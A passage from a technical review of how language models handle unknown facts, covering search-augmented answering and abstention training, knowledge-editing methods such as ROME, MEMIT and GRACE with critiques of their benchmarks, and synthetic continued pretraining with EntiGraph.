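This pattern could be a problem for on-demand retrieval. A search can help with an obscure paper but can at best confirm that an invented one does not exist. If a model uses the same sense of familiarity to decide whether to search, it will skip the searches that would help most, though the experiment did not test that decision directly. Reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models declined. GPT-5.2 declined more often when it could reason first, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to decline less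 often.

### Search scores and closed-book scores

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite tests closed-book answering and search separately. Its closed-book part, Parametric, asks trivia questions and allows no tools, while its Search part gives the model a web search tool. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs the suite for Google DeepMind and keeps some of the questions private so that developers cannot train on them (Google DeepMind, 2025).

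The table gives accuracy percentages from December 2025. The Opus scores come from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, and the others come from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025).

| Model | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

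The two parts use different questions, so the difference between their scores does not measure the effect of search. In these scores, closed-book accuracy does not reliably predict how well a model answers with search: Opus scored far below Gemini 2.5 Pro on the trivia questions but well above it with search. Accuracy counts "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model that often declines can have a low closed-book score without making many false statements.

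### Searching when no answer exists

A search engine nearly always returns something, even for a question that has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested whether this makes models less willing to decline. The researchers, who worked at Apple and Duke University, assembled 1,188 questions, half answerable and half not. The unanswerable ones were of three kinds:

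- questions whose answer nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup;
- questions with a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay;
- questions that leave out something essential, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

The test paired unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject, such as how many cubs a tiger has. Nine models answered the questions with and without a search tool, which they could use up to ten times per question. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, counting clear expressions of uncertainty and requests for clarification as declining to answer. Its grades matched human grades 84% of the time.

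With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%. But models correctly declined to answer only 47.7% of the unanswerable questions, down 7.0 points from 54.7%. The paper's figures for these changes, 24.0% and 12.8%, are relative.

More than half of the average loss in correct declining comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which correctly declined 60.8% of the time without search and 27.5% with it. For most of the other eight models the loss was modest. Their average fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. (The paper's average of 54.7% seems a little high, since its listed scores for the nine models average 53.6%.) In this test, search improved accuracy on answerable questions for every model.

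The evidence on resource use is stronger. Xie and colleagues count each generated token as 1, each token the model reads as 0.25 and each search as 500, then divide the total by the number of correct responses. For example, a response with 300 generated tokens, 2,000 input tokens and two searches uses 300 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,800 units. If half of such responses are correct, that is 3,600 units per correct response. Search doubled the average number of units per correct response from 382 to 765. A "deep research" version of OpenAI's o4-mini, which searches at length before it writes, used 38,900.

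More searching also brought diminishing returns. When the researchers raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, accuracy peaked at about seven searches, and most of the gain came from the first. The model also kept getting worse at declining unanswerable questions as the limit rose. For most models, the most expensive outcome was trying to answer an unanswerable question, because the model kept looking for evidence that did not exist.

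How often the models correctly declined to answer seemed to depend heavily on what the search returned. Another model sorted the retrieved documents into those that appeared to support an answer and those that indicated that the question had none. Six models correctly declined only 16–20% of the time when all the documents appeared to support an answer, and 89–99% of the time when all of them indicated that there was none. The two groups contained different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Documents indicating that a question had no answer were also rare, at 13–22% of what the searches found. People write about past World Cups, but they rarely write that the winner of the 2030 one is unknown.

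Adding ten artificial documents of this kind for every question raised the rate of correct refusals by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search ranked them too low. Adding a few examples of appropriate refusals to the prompt worked better. The same six models then correctly declined 63.4% of unanswerable questions, up from 50.2%, while their accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. This improvement is several times larger than the harm that search had done to them. Much of the failure to decline therefore seems to come from how developers instruct models, and less from search itself.

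### Training models to skip needless searches

Instructions do not change the incentives set by training, and Search-R1's reward does not discourage unnecessary searches. Tang and colleagues trained a model with a reward for the final answer only, and by training step 50 nearly every attempt included a search. The share of searches made after the model already had enough evidence rose to about half.

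The obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward for each search. Tang and colleagues tried this, and the model stopped searching even when it needed to. Training collapsed at around step 250. Their method, SAAS, instead works out during training which searches a question requires. The model makes one group of attempts with search switched off and another with it on, and the method compares the results:

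- If at least two attempts without search are correct, the question needs no search, and every search costs a small amount α.
- If no attempt succeeds without search but at least one succeeds with it, the question needs search. Only searches beyond the smallest number used in any correct attempt cost α.
- In all other cases, searches are free.

The penalty applies only when the answer is fully correct, so a wrong answer never gains from fewer searches. With an illustrative α of 0.1, a correct answer that used two searches when none were needed earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and one that used three when two were needed earns 0.9. SAAS also delays the penalty until accuracy has stopped improving, so that the model learns to search before it learns to avoid unnecessary searches.

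The table shows averages over seven question sets for Qwen2.5-7B. HiPRAG is a competing method that rewards or penalises individual search steps. The fourth column covers only questions that the model could answer unaided.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Searches per question | Searched without needing to (%) | Searches after enough evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9 | 1.25 | 82.8 | 18.9 |
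| HiPRAG | 49.8 | 2.19 | 100.0 | 19.5 |
| SAAS | 48.7 | 0.97 | 45.9 | 6.3 |

SAAS used fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG and was 1.1 points less accurate. On the 3-billion-parameter model, SAAS was more accurate than HiPRAG (45.8% against 43.6%) and used fewer searches (1.13 against 1.89). Its accuracy on this smaller model fell to 40.9% when the researchers applied the penalty from the start, and to 42.8% when they sorted the questions once, before training, and never updated the labels. GPT-4 graded these answers, so the percentages are not comparable with the exact-match scores in the Search-R1 paper.

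Training improved the model's self-knowledge, but it still searched on almost half of the questions it could answer alone. SAAS also does not address the most resource-intensive case in the study by Xie and colleagues, questions whose answers nobody knows. Every attempt at these questions fails with and without search, so they fall into the last group, where the model is not penalized for searching.

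### Training search agents to decline

When a search fails, a model trained like Search-R1 loses no reward by guessing. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) change this by rewarding the model for declining to answer. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "not enough information" earns a value in between.

The right reward for declining is hard to choose. With a fixed reward of just 0.05, a model that had not yet learned to search declined 99.9% of questions, because declining was easier than learning to search. Mixing unanswerable questions into the training data gave inconsistent results. When they made up 30% of the data, a model trained from scratch declined 52.2% of test questions, while one first trained on examples of good searches declined 1.8%.

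The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, AWA-RL, sets a different reward for each question. They first measure p, the share of attempts in which an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly, and raise very low values to 0.05. The basic reward for declining is

R = 1 − p^γ

where γ, between 0 and 1, is what they call the courage factor. A lower γ makes declining less attractive. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 40% of attempts, so that a guess earns 0.4 on average. With γ at 1, declining earns 0.6 and is the better choice. With γ at 0.2, declining earns only 0.17, and the model does better to answer. Ignoring later adjustments, the break-even point moves from a success rate of 50% to one of about 25%.

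During training, the reward for declining falls towards −1 if the model declines more often than the success rates predict, and rises towards 1 if it declines less often. For example, if the expected rate is 30% and the model declines 65% of the questions in a batch, it is halfway between 30% and 100%. A basic reward of 0.28 therefore moves halfway to −1, which gives −0.36. This keeps the model from learning to decline every question.

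Zhang and colleagues tested AWA-RL with Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of multi-hop questions, after the model had learned from 5,000 examples of good searches. Precision is the share of correct answers among the questions the model did not decline.

| Reward for declining | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 64.9 |
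| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4 | 30.6 | 69.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 66.2 |

With γ at 0.2, the model gave about 23 fewer correct answers and about 157 fewer wrong ones per thousand questions than the version with no reward for declining. This is an improvement wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. The score that combines accuracy and precision rose from 55.6 to 58.5, a relative gain of 5.2%. AWA-RL also did better than a fixed reward, with almost the same accuracy and higher precision (69.9% against 64.9%).

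Every question in the three test sets has an answer, so the experiment measures whether a model declines when its search or reasoning fails. It does not test whether AWA-RL would help with questions that cannot be answered, such as those about tiger eggs or the 2030 World Cup. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a reward based on past success could make a model decline more often on questions involving minority cultures and less common languages, where it starts with less knowledge. Users with those questions would get fewer false answers, but the model would also decline some questions that a search might have answered.

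## Editing facts in the weights: ROME and its successors

Knowledge editing corrects a fact in a model's weights once, so that the model doesn't need to search when someone asks about it later. If an edit works, a model that used to name Keir Starmer as prime minister will name Andy Burnham, and its other answers will stay the same. Keeping the other answers the same is harder than changing the edited one, because a model's facts share the same weights.

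*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single matrix in the model. Many later weight-editing methods build on ROME.

### Where the model stores a fact

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents what the model has computed about that token so far. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to this state. A feed-forward network then processes each token's state separately and adds the result to it.

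The feed-forward network has two matrices. The first, followed by a simple non-linear function, turns the hidden state into a list of numbers k, the key. The second, W, multiplies the key to give a value, v = Wk, which the network adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of facts, in which the key identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value carries what the model has learned about it, such as its location in Seattle. The same matrix W multiplies every key.

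To find out which layers matter for a fact, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" in three ways:

1. A normal run records every hidden state.
2. A corrupted run adds random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which makes "Seattle" less probable.
3. Further corrupted runs each restore one hidden state to its normal value and measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

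Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of a feed-forward network brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

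ROME edits also generalised best in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, that causal tracing does not help predict which feed-forward layer is best to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was stored in the edited layer.

### How ROME changes one fact

Suppose developers want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME takes three steps.

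1. It computes the key, k\*. It runs the subject's name through the model after 50 short random openings and averages the keys at the last token of the name.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes "Paris" the likely completion when the layer outputs it. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the same kind of thing.
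3. It changes W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the value the developers want for the key k\* and the value W currently produces for it. C is the covariance of the keys, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, and it shows which directions keys commonly point in. The change is "rank-one" because each of its columns is a multiple of the same vector, Λ.

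A two-dimensional example shows how the edit affects other facts. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that W returns every key unchanged. The edit must make the key (1, 0) return (0, 1). The gap between the new and old outputs is (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
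| (0, 1), an unrelated fact | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a related fact | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit adds the gap to each key's value in proportion to the key's component along (1, 0). The unrelated key is at right angles to the edited key, so its value doesn't change. The related key's value shifts by 60% of the gap, even though that fact was not meant to change.

The covariance reduces this damage for common keys. Suppose keys along (0.6, 0.8) carried ten times as much weight in the Wikipedia sample as keys at right angles to them. ROME would then add only 9% of the gap to the related key. But the unrelated key, (0, 1), would now give about (0.64, 0.36), so the edit would change a fact that it did not affect before. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for keys to stay apart, but the same trade-off applies. Facts about obscure subjects may get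 the least protection.

A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. An edit that makes the model complete "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Andy Burnham" may not help it answer which office Burnham holds.

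Even a successful edit can lead to new false statements. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give medicine as the physicist Pierre Curie's field, the model then generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. They describe ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and did not intend it for large-scale updates.

### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), computes one change for a whole batch of facts. It chooses the change Δ that minimises

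Σ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the facts to edit, where each key kᵢ should produce the value mᵢ. The second covers a large sample of keys for other facts, whose values should stay the same, and λ sets how strongly MEMIT preserves those values. This problem also has an exact solution, so MEMIT needs no further training once it has the target values.

Unlike ROME, MEMIT does not force edits to succeed completely. In the two-dimensional example, if the protected keys have a combined weight of 0.25 in every direction, the edited key produces (0.2, 0.8) instead of the target (0, 1). MEMIT makes up for this shortfall by spreading the change over several consecutive layers. It computes the ideal hidden state only for the last of these layers and gives each earlier layer an equal share of the remaining gap to that state.

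That shortcut is imprecise because later layers transform what earlier ones add. In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in layers 4 to 8 and compared the direction of each layer's change with the direction of its effect at layer 8. The cosine similarity was 0.72 for layer 7 but only 0.34 for layer 4. The early changes still help somewhat, since the cosine is positive, but much of their effect goes in other directions. They propose computing the target at the first edited layer instead and running the model forward to get the targets for the later layers.

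The MEMIT paper reports that the method can make about 100 times as many edits at once as other methods could. But when Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied MEMIT repeatedly to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, later edits erased some earlier ones and increasingly affected neighbouring facts. MEMIT still erased almost three times fewer edited facts than ROME did.

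Chen and colleagues explain mathematically why edits interfere. The overlap between two changes to W equals the overlap between their gaps times the overlap between their keys, after an adjustment for the protected facts. If either overlap is zero, the two changes are independent. Their 2026 method therefore adds a penalty to confine each gap to as few dimensions as possible.

AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), protects other facts more strictly than MEMIT. It limits the weight change to directions in which a sample of protected keys has almost no component, so their values barely change. To protect the related key (0.6, 0.8) fully in the example, the edit must add nothing to its value. The edited key can still give the value (0, 1), but the key (0, 1) then gives (0.75, 0.25), because in two dimensions an edit that protects one key must change the value of any key that lies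 along a different line. A real layer has more spare directions, but AlphaEdit can only protect facts whose keys resemble those in its sample.

### Keeping the new fact outside the original weights

Some editing methods add a memory to avoid interference between weights. SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores corrections in an explicit memory. A classifier estimates whether any stored correction applies to a question. If one does, a second, smaller model answers using that correction. Otherwise, the original model answers. This leaves the original model unchanged, but developers have to train both the classifier and the smaller model, and the smaller model may write worse answers than the original.

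GRACE (Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) uses a codebook as its implicit memory. Each entry has a key, which is a stored activity pattern, along with a replacement and a radius. GRACE substitutes the replacement only if the activity for a new question falls within the radius of the key. For example, if an entry has the key (1, 0) and a radius of 0.5, a related fact at (0.6, 0.8) is 0.89 away and is unaffected. A rewording of the edited question at (0.9, 0.3) is 0.32 away and gets the new answer, but another at (0.7, 0.5) is 0.58 away and gets the old one. A larger radius would catch more rewordings but also more unrelated questions.

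WISE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes its edits in a copy of part of the model's weights. For each question, it selects either the original weights or the edited copy.

### The four usual tests

Researchers usually ask four things about an edit:

- Success: does the model give the new answer to the question used for the edit? Papers also call this efficacy or reliability.
- Rewording: does it give the new answer when the question is phrased differently? This is generalisation.
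- Unrelated facts: do its other answers stay the same? This is locality or specificity.
- Consequences: does it use the new fact in reasoning, for example to say which region the new prime minister used to lead as mayor? This is portability.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, to cover the first three. It checks whether unrelated facts stay unchanged by testing nearby subjects for which the original answer should remain true. The table shows percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these edits. MEND edits a model by training a second network to predict the weight changes.

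| Method | Success | Rewording | Nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method here that did well in all three columns. But to pass the first test, an edit only has to make the new answer more probable than the old one. A model that gives the new answer, "Paris", a probability of 0.02 and the old answer, "Seattle", 0.01 would pass, but it would probably write neither.

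### *The Mirage of Model Editing*: removing the hints

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, examined how later papers came to report success rates of around 96%. They identified four features of the standard tests that make the scores too high:

- The test repeats the prompt used for the edit, without the instructions that normally come before a question.
- Teacher forcing keeps one mistake from leading to another.
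- The tester cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one.
- The score gives credit for each matching token, even if the whole answer is wrong.

Their realistic test puts an instruction before the question, lets the model write until it stops by itself, and has GPT-4o-mini judge the answer. They also built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and used only the questions each model had got wrong before editing.

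On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods averaged a 38.5% success rate when each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. The table gives success rates for Llama 3 8B, in per cent, and its last column covers 1,000 edits made one after another to the same model. FT-M fine-tunes one feed-forward layer on the answer alone. ROME is a later version that corrects an inconsistency in the original code.

| Method | Standard test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits |
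|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 |

The method of testing affects scores more than the choice of questions does. When Yang and colleagues switched to the realistic test, scores also fell sharply on CounterFact and on the older test set zsRE.

They then varied one feature at a time, using 3,000 questions. Cutting answers to the right length had one of the largest effects. ROME scored 95.4% when the tester cut the answers and 47.8% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own, and FT-M fell from 100% to 20.2%. The edited models often gave the correct answer and then added text that spoiled it. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Others kept repeating a correct name. A user could still find the right name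 in such an answer, so part of the drop reflects a failure to stop rather than a missing fact.

With the other three hints still in place, the added instruction lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, while the other methods lost only five to seven points. This is expected of a codebook with a radius, because the extra text changes the layer's activity and can move it too far from the stored key.

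Repeated edits also damage a model's answers to unrelated questions. Llama 3 8B scored zero on such questions after 1,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, and 0.4% after 1,000 with FT-M. GRACE did not change those answers, but the model learned almost nothing from its edits. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, although no method reached 30% with any batch size.

Researchers have since acted on some of these criticisms. Chen and colleagues, for example, use a stricter score that avoids teacher forcing. But they make all 2,000 edits in one batch, which suits MEMIT best and is also the starting point for their own method. Their experiment therefore does not test whether edits survive when new ones are added every week.

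### WikiBigEdit: half a million changes

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested that situation on a far larger scale in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024, extracted the facts that editors had added or changed, and turned them into 506,035 question-answer pairs. They then updated five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in eight stages and tested them after each stage.

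On Llama 2 7B, three weight-editing methods (ROME, its corrected version and MEMIT) collapsed within a few hundred updates. WISE did not collapse, but its accuracy declined steadily over the first 10,000 updates, about 2% of the full stream, until it was no better than the unedited model's.

Thede and colleagues compared these methods with two simpler approaches. The first, retrieval, stores every question-answer pair and adds to the prompt the two pairs closest to the user's question. The second is continued training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In one version, they merged the result into the model after each stage, weighting the newly trained weights at 25% and the previous weights at 75%.

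The table shows Llama 3 8B's percentage accuracy, averaged over the eight stages. The "persona" questions cover the same facts in the style of a character such as a pirate or detective. The two-step questions combine two updates, for example, that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod.

| Method | Original question | Reworded | Persona | Two-step | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
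| No update | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| Retrieval | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| LoRA | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 47.7 | 58.2 |

The 99.2% for retrieval is a poor measure of ordinary use, because the memory contains the test questions word for word, each with its answer. Reworded questions are a fairer test, and retrieval still led on them by more than 26 points. It was much less useful for two-step questions. These leave out the middle item, here the iPod, so the search found both necessary facts only 10% of the time. Even when both facts were in the prompt, the models struggled to combine them. Answering with retrieval took at most twice as long.

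Plain LoRA worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, but then the models began to lose what they had learned. It was also unreliable. Mistral 7B averaged 29.2% on the original questions with LoRA, down from 48.8% before any update. With merging, training took effect more slowly but was much more stable, and the same model reached 61.8%.

The models scored 41–50% on the original questions before any update, although the paper classes 82% of those questions as unsolved, so the accuracy figure may give credit for partly correct answers. Retrieval and merging also improved answers about unrelated facts by about ten points, perhaps because the models learned the expected format, and some of their gains on the other questions may have the same cause. Neither problem changes the poor result for the weight-editing methods, which scored no better than the unedited model on the same scale.

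### HalluEditBench: errors the models really make

Older tests of knowledge editing often include facts that the model already gets right. Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) that an unedited Llama 2 7B scored between 37% and 61% on three common editing datasets. Their test, HalluEditBench, therefore includes only facts that the tested model got wrong. They asked three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions based on Wikidata and chose about 2,000 errors from each, in nine fields such as health, business and geography.

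Some methods had much lower success rates when the starting score was zero. FT-M fell from almost 100% on the older datasets to about 60% here on two of the models, and MEMIT fell similarly. The ranking, from worst to best, was generally fine-tuning with a limit on the change, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, in-context editing and GRACE. The top two, GRACE and in-context editing (which puts the correct fact in the prompt), both leave the original weights unchanged.

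GRACE probably ranks first in HalluEditBench despite failing almost completely in *The Mirage of Model Editing* because HalluEditBench measures success with the same question used for the edit, which is where a codebook works best. When Huang and colleagues reworded the question, reversed it or made it multiple-choice, GRACE did worse than the unedited model. Only in-context editing brought more than a slight improvement on these questions.

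They also tested whether an edit changes other answers that depend on it. If the edit changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, the answer to where the chief scientist was born should change from Russia to Poland. Most methods lowered scores on such questions below the unedited model's, and in-context editing raised them only marginally. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, every method except FT-M and in-context editing also changed more than 60% of the answers to unrelated questions about the same subject.

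In a final test, the model was told up to ten times that its corrected answer was wrong. Models corrected with in-context editing or GRACE readily dropped the corrected answer. Llama 3 and Mistral models edited with ROME or MEMIT kept it almost as often after ten objections as before the first. This is an advantage of changing the weights, but only when the edit has succeeded.

### Editing against invented software packages

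Editing can also target a recurring behavior instead of a single fact. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can register a malicious package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these recommendations by editing three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

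ROME and MEMIT are poorly suited to correcting invented package names, because they need a subject and one correct answer. A request for packages that handle weather data has no single subject, and several answers can be right. BOUND first measures which of the model's matrices most affect its preference for invented names over real ones. It then attaches small LoRA matrices to the five with the largest effect and trains them to make the real packages more probable and the invented ones less probable, while keeping other predictions close to the original.

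Each edit used 50 requests that had often led a model to invent packages. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on other such requests, in per cent. A package counts as invented unless it had a release on PyPI, the main Python package index, before the model's training cutoff.

| Method | Answers with an invented package | Share of names that are invented | Answers with a real package |
|---|---|---|---|
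| Unedited model | 84 | 43 | 82 |
| ROME | 16 | 43 | 1 |
| MEMIT | 74 | 39 | 83 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56 | 35 | 83 |
| BOUND | 40 | 20 | 84 |

ROME scores best in the first column because the model almost stopped naming packages after the edit. The few names it still gave were as unreliable as before. MEMIT changed little.

Across the three models, BOUND cut the share of invented package names on new requests from 44% to 15%. It helped less on other tasks, where the share fell by about a third when the models wrote installation commands and by only an eighth when they wrote whole programs. The test only checks that a package exists, so a package counted as "real" may still be useless for the task.

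BOUND mostly teaches a model what not to say, so it is closer to refusal training than to ROME. Its success does not show that weight editing can reliably supply missing facts.

### Does adding a fact differ from replacing one?

Most examples in this field replace one answer with another, such as Seattle with Paris, but a model with model-specific unknown knowledge needs a fact added. There are reasons to expect editing to work better for adding facts than for replacing them, and other reasons to expect it to work worse.

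When a model has learned the old answer well, an edit has to overcome it, and related facts in other weights still fit the old answer. If the fact is missing, there is no established answer to overcome. But if the subject is obscure, its key may be similar to the keys of other obscure subjects, and the edit would disturb the facts about those subjects more. In the two-dimensional example, its key would be close to (1, 0) instead of at right angles to it.

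None of the three large tests reports additions and replacements separately. WikiBigEdit mixes new facts with changed ones. HalluEditBench and QAEdit start from wrong answers, but a wrong answer may be an outdated fact, a learned error or a guess. The models in HalluEditBench answered some rewordings of the questions correctly before any edit, so some of the facts may not have been missing, and a better question might have been enough to retrieve them.

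The results of Yang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between replacing a fact and supplying one. Most CounterFact edits replace an answer that the model already favours, while QAEdit supplies answers to questions it got wrong. In the realistic test with single edits, ROME succeeded on 84–88% of CounterFact edits and 56–69% of QAEdit edits, depending on the model, and MEMIT showed a similar gap. Replacing a fact was therefore not obviously harder than supplying one. On reworded questions, however, ROME's success rates were similar on the two sets, at 42–49% for CounterFact and 41–57% for QAEdit. The sets also differ in wording and answer length, which could explain these results.

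A direct test would sample each question many times before editing, as Aijaz and colleagues did with facts about Arab culture. It would separate questions where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer from questions where its answers vary, then apply the same editing method to both groups.

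## Fine-tuning on new facts, and how it compares with retrieval

Fine-tuning can use ordinary text, such as a month of news or a company's manuals, whereas weight-editing methods such as ROME need each new fact written as a subject and an answer. Fine-tuning also continues the kind of training that gave the model its existing facts.

Developers fine-tune models on new facts in two main ways. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token of documents that contain the facts. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to answer a set of questions about them. To teach a model about Andy Burnham's appointment as prime minister, a developer could train it on news reports from July 2026, or on pairs such as "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" and "Andy Burnham". The pairs are closer to what users ask, but someone has to write them, usually with another language model,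 and the fine-tuned model learns little about facts that no question covers.

### Why one mention is not enough

Suppose a document states once that "Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister". Training on this sentence makes "prime minister" more probable after the two names, but it does much less to make "Andy Burnham" more probable when a user asks who the prime minister is. A model that learns "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B, which researchers call the reversal curse. A second sentence, such as "Britain's new prime minister is Andy Burnham", trains the model to give the name after the office.

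A model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it, according to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024). Well-known facts appear in many forms in pretraining text, but facts in a small private collection may appear only once.

Experiments with small collections show the same need for variety. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 Wikipedia passages and asked it 974 questions about them without showing it the passages. It answered 58.2% correctly after training on five generated versions of each passage and 70.7% after training on 27 versions.

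Abonizio and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on their 117 news articles alone improved accuracy only modestly. Accuracy kept rising as they added up to 40 rewritten versions of each article. Using four different rewriting instructions worked better than using one instruction to paraphrase, and brought the model close to the accuracy it had when a search supplied the whole article. One of the four asked for questions and answers, which may have resembled the test questions, since GPT-4o wrote both. Without that instruction, the trained model only came close to the accuracy it had when a search supplied short chunks, which was clearly lower than with whole articles. Llama 2's paraphrases helped about as much as GPT-4o's, so developers may not need a stronger model for this step.

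### EntiGraph: turning 1.3 million tokens into 455 million

Yang and colleagues designed EntiGraph to produce this variety systematically.

1. A language model reads a document and lists its main entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. The system gives it the document again with two or three of those entities, and it writes a text about how they are related in the document.
3. The system repeats this for every pair of entities and for some groups of three.
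4. Developers continue the target model's pretraining on all the generated text.

A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so the system never has to rely on the model to generate a new angle. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a training process in which each batch has a 10% chance of coming from general web text instead, which limits the loss of older knowledge.

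Yang and colleagues tested the method on 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. They used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the 1.3 million tokens of text to 455 million, then trained Llama 3 8B on the result. The table shows the model's accuracy on 4,609 four-option questions.

| Set-up | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| No training, no documents | 39.5 |
| EntiGraph training, no documents | 56.2 |
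| No training, with retrieval | 60.4 |
| EntiGraph training, with retrieval | 62.6 |

Training gave 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave, even though the retrieval system found the right article for 99.6% of the questions. Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse. Training on simple paraphrases helped, but accuracy rose more slowly as the amount of text increased.

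With EntiGraph, each doubling of the generated text added roughly the same number of percentage points, up to the full 455 million tokens. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. Suppose the documents link A to B and B to C. A model that only memorises what it reads learns those two links but not the one from A to C, which a generated text about A and C would state outright. After t generated texts, the share of all possible links that the model has learned is roughly

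p + C · (1 − Σ μ(k) · (1 − a(k))^t)

Here p is the share that the documents state directly, and C is the further share that can be worked out from them. The sum runs over kinds of link, where μ(k) is the proportion of links of kind k and a(k) is the chance that one new text covers such a link. If a(k) is 1%, 100 texts cover 63% of these links and 1,000 cover nearly all of them. If a(k) is 0.1%, 100 texts cover 10% and 1,000 cover 63%. When easy and hard links are mixed, gains therefore continue for a long time, but each further gain takes more texts. The gains end when the generated texts have covered everything that follows from the documents.

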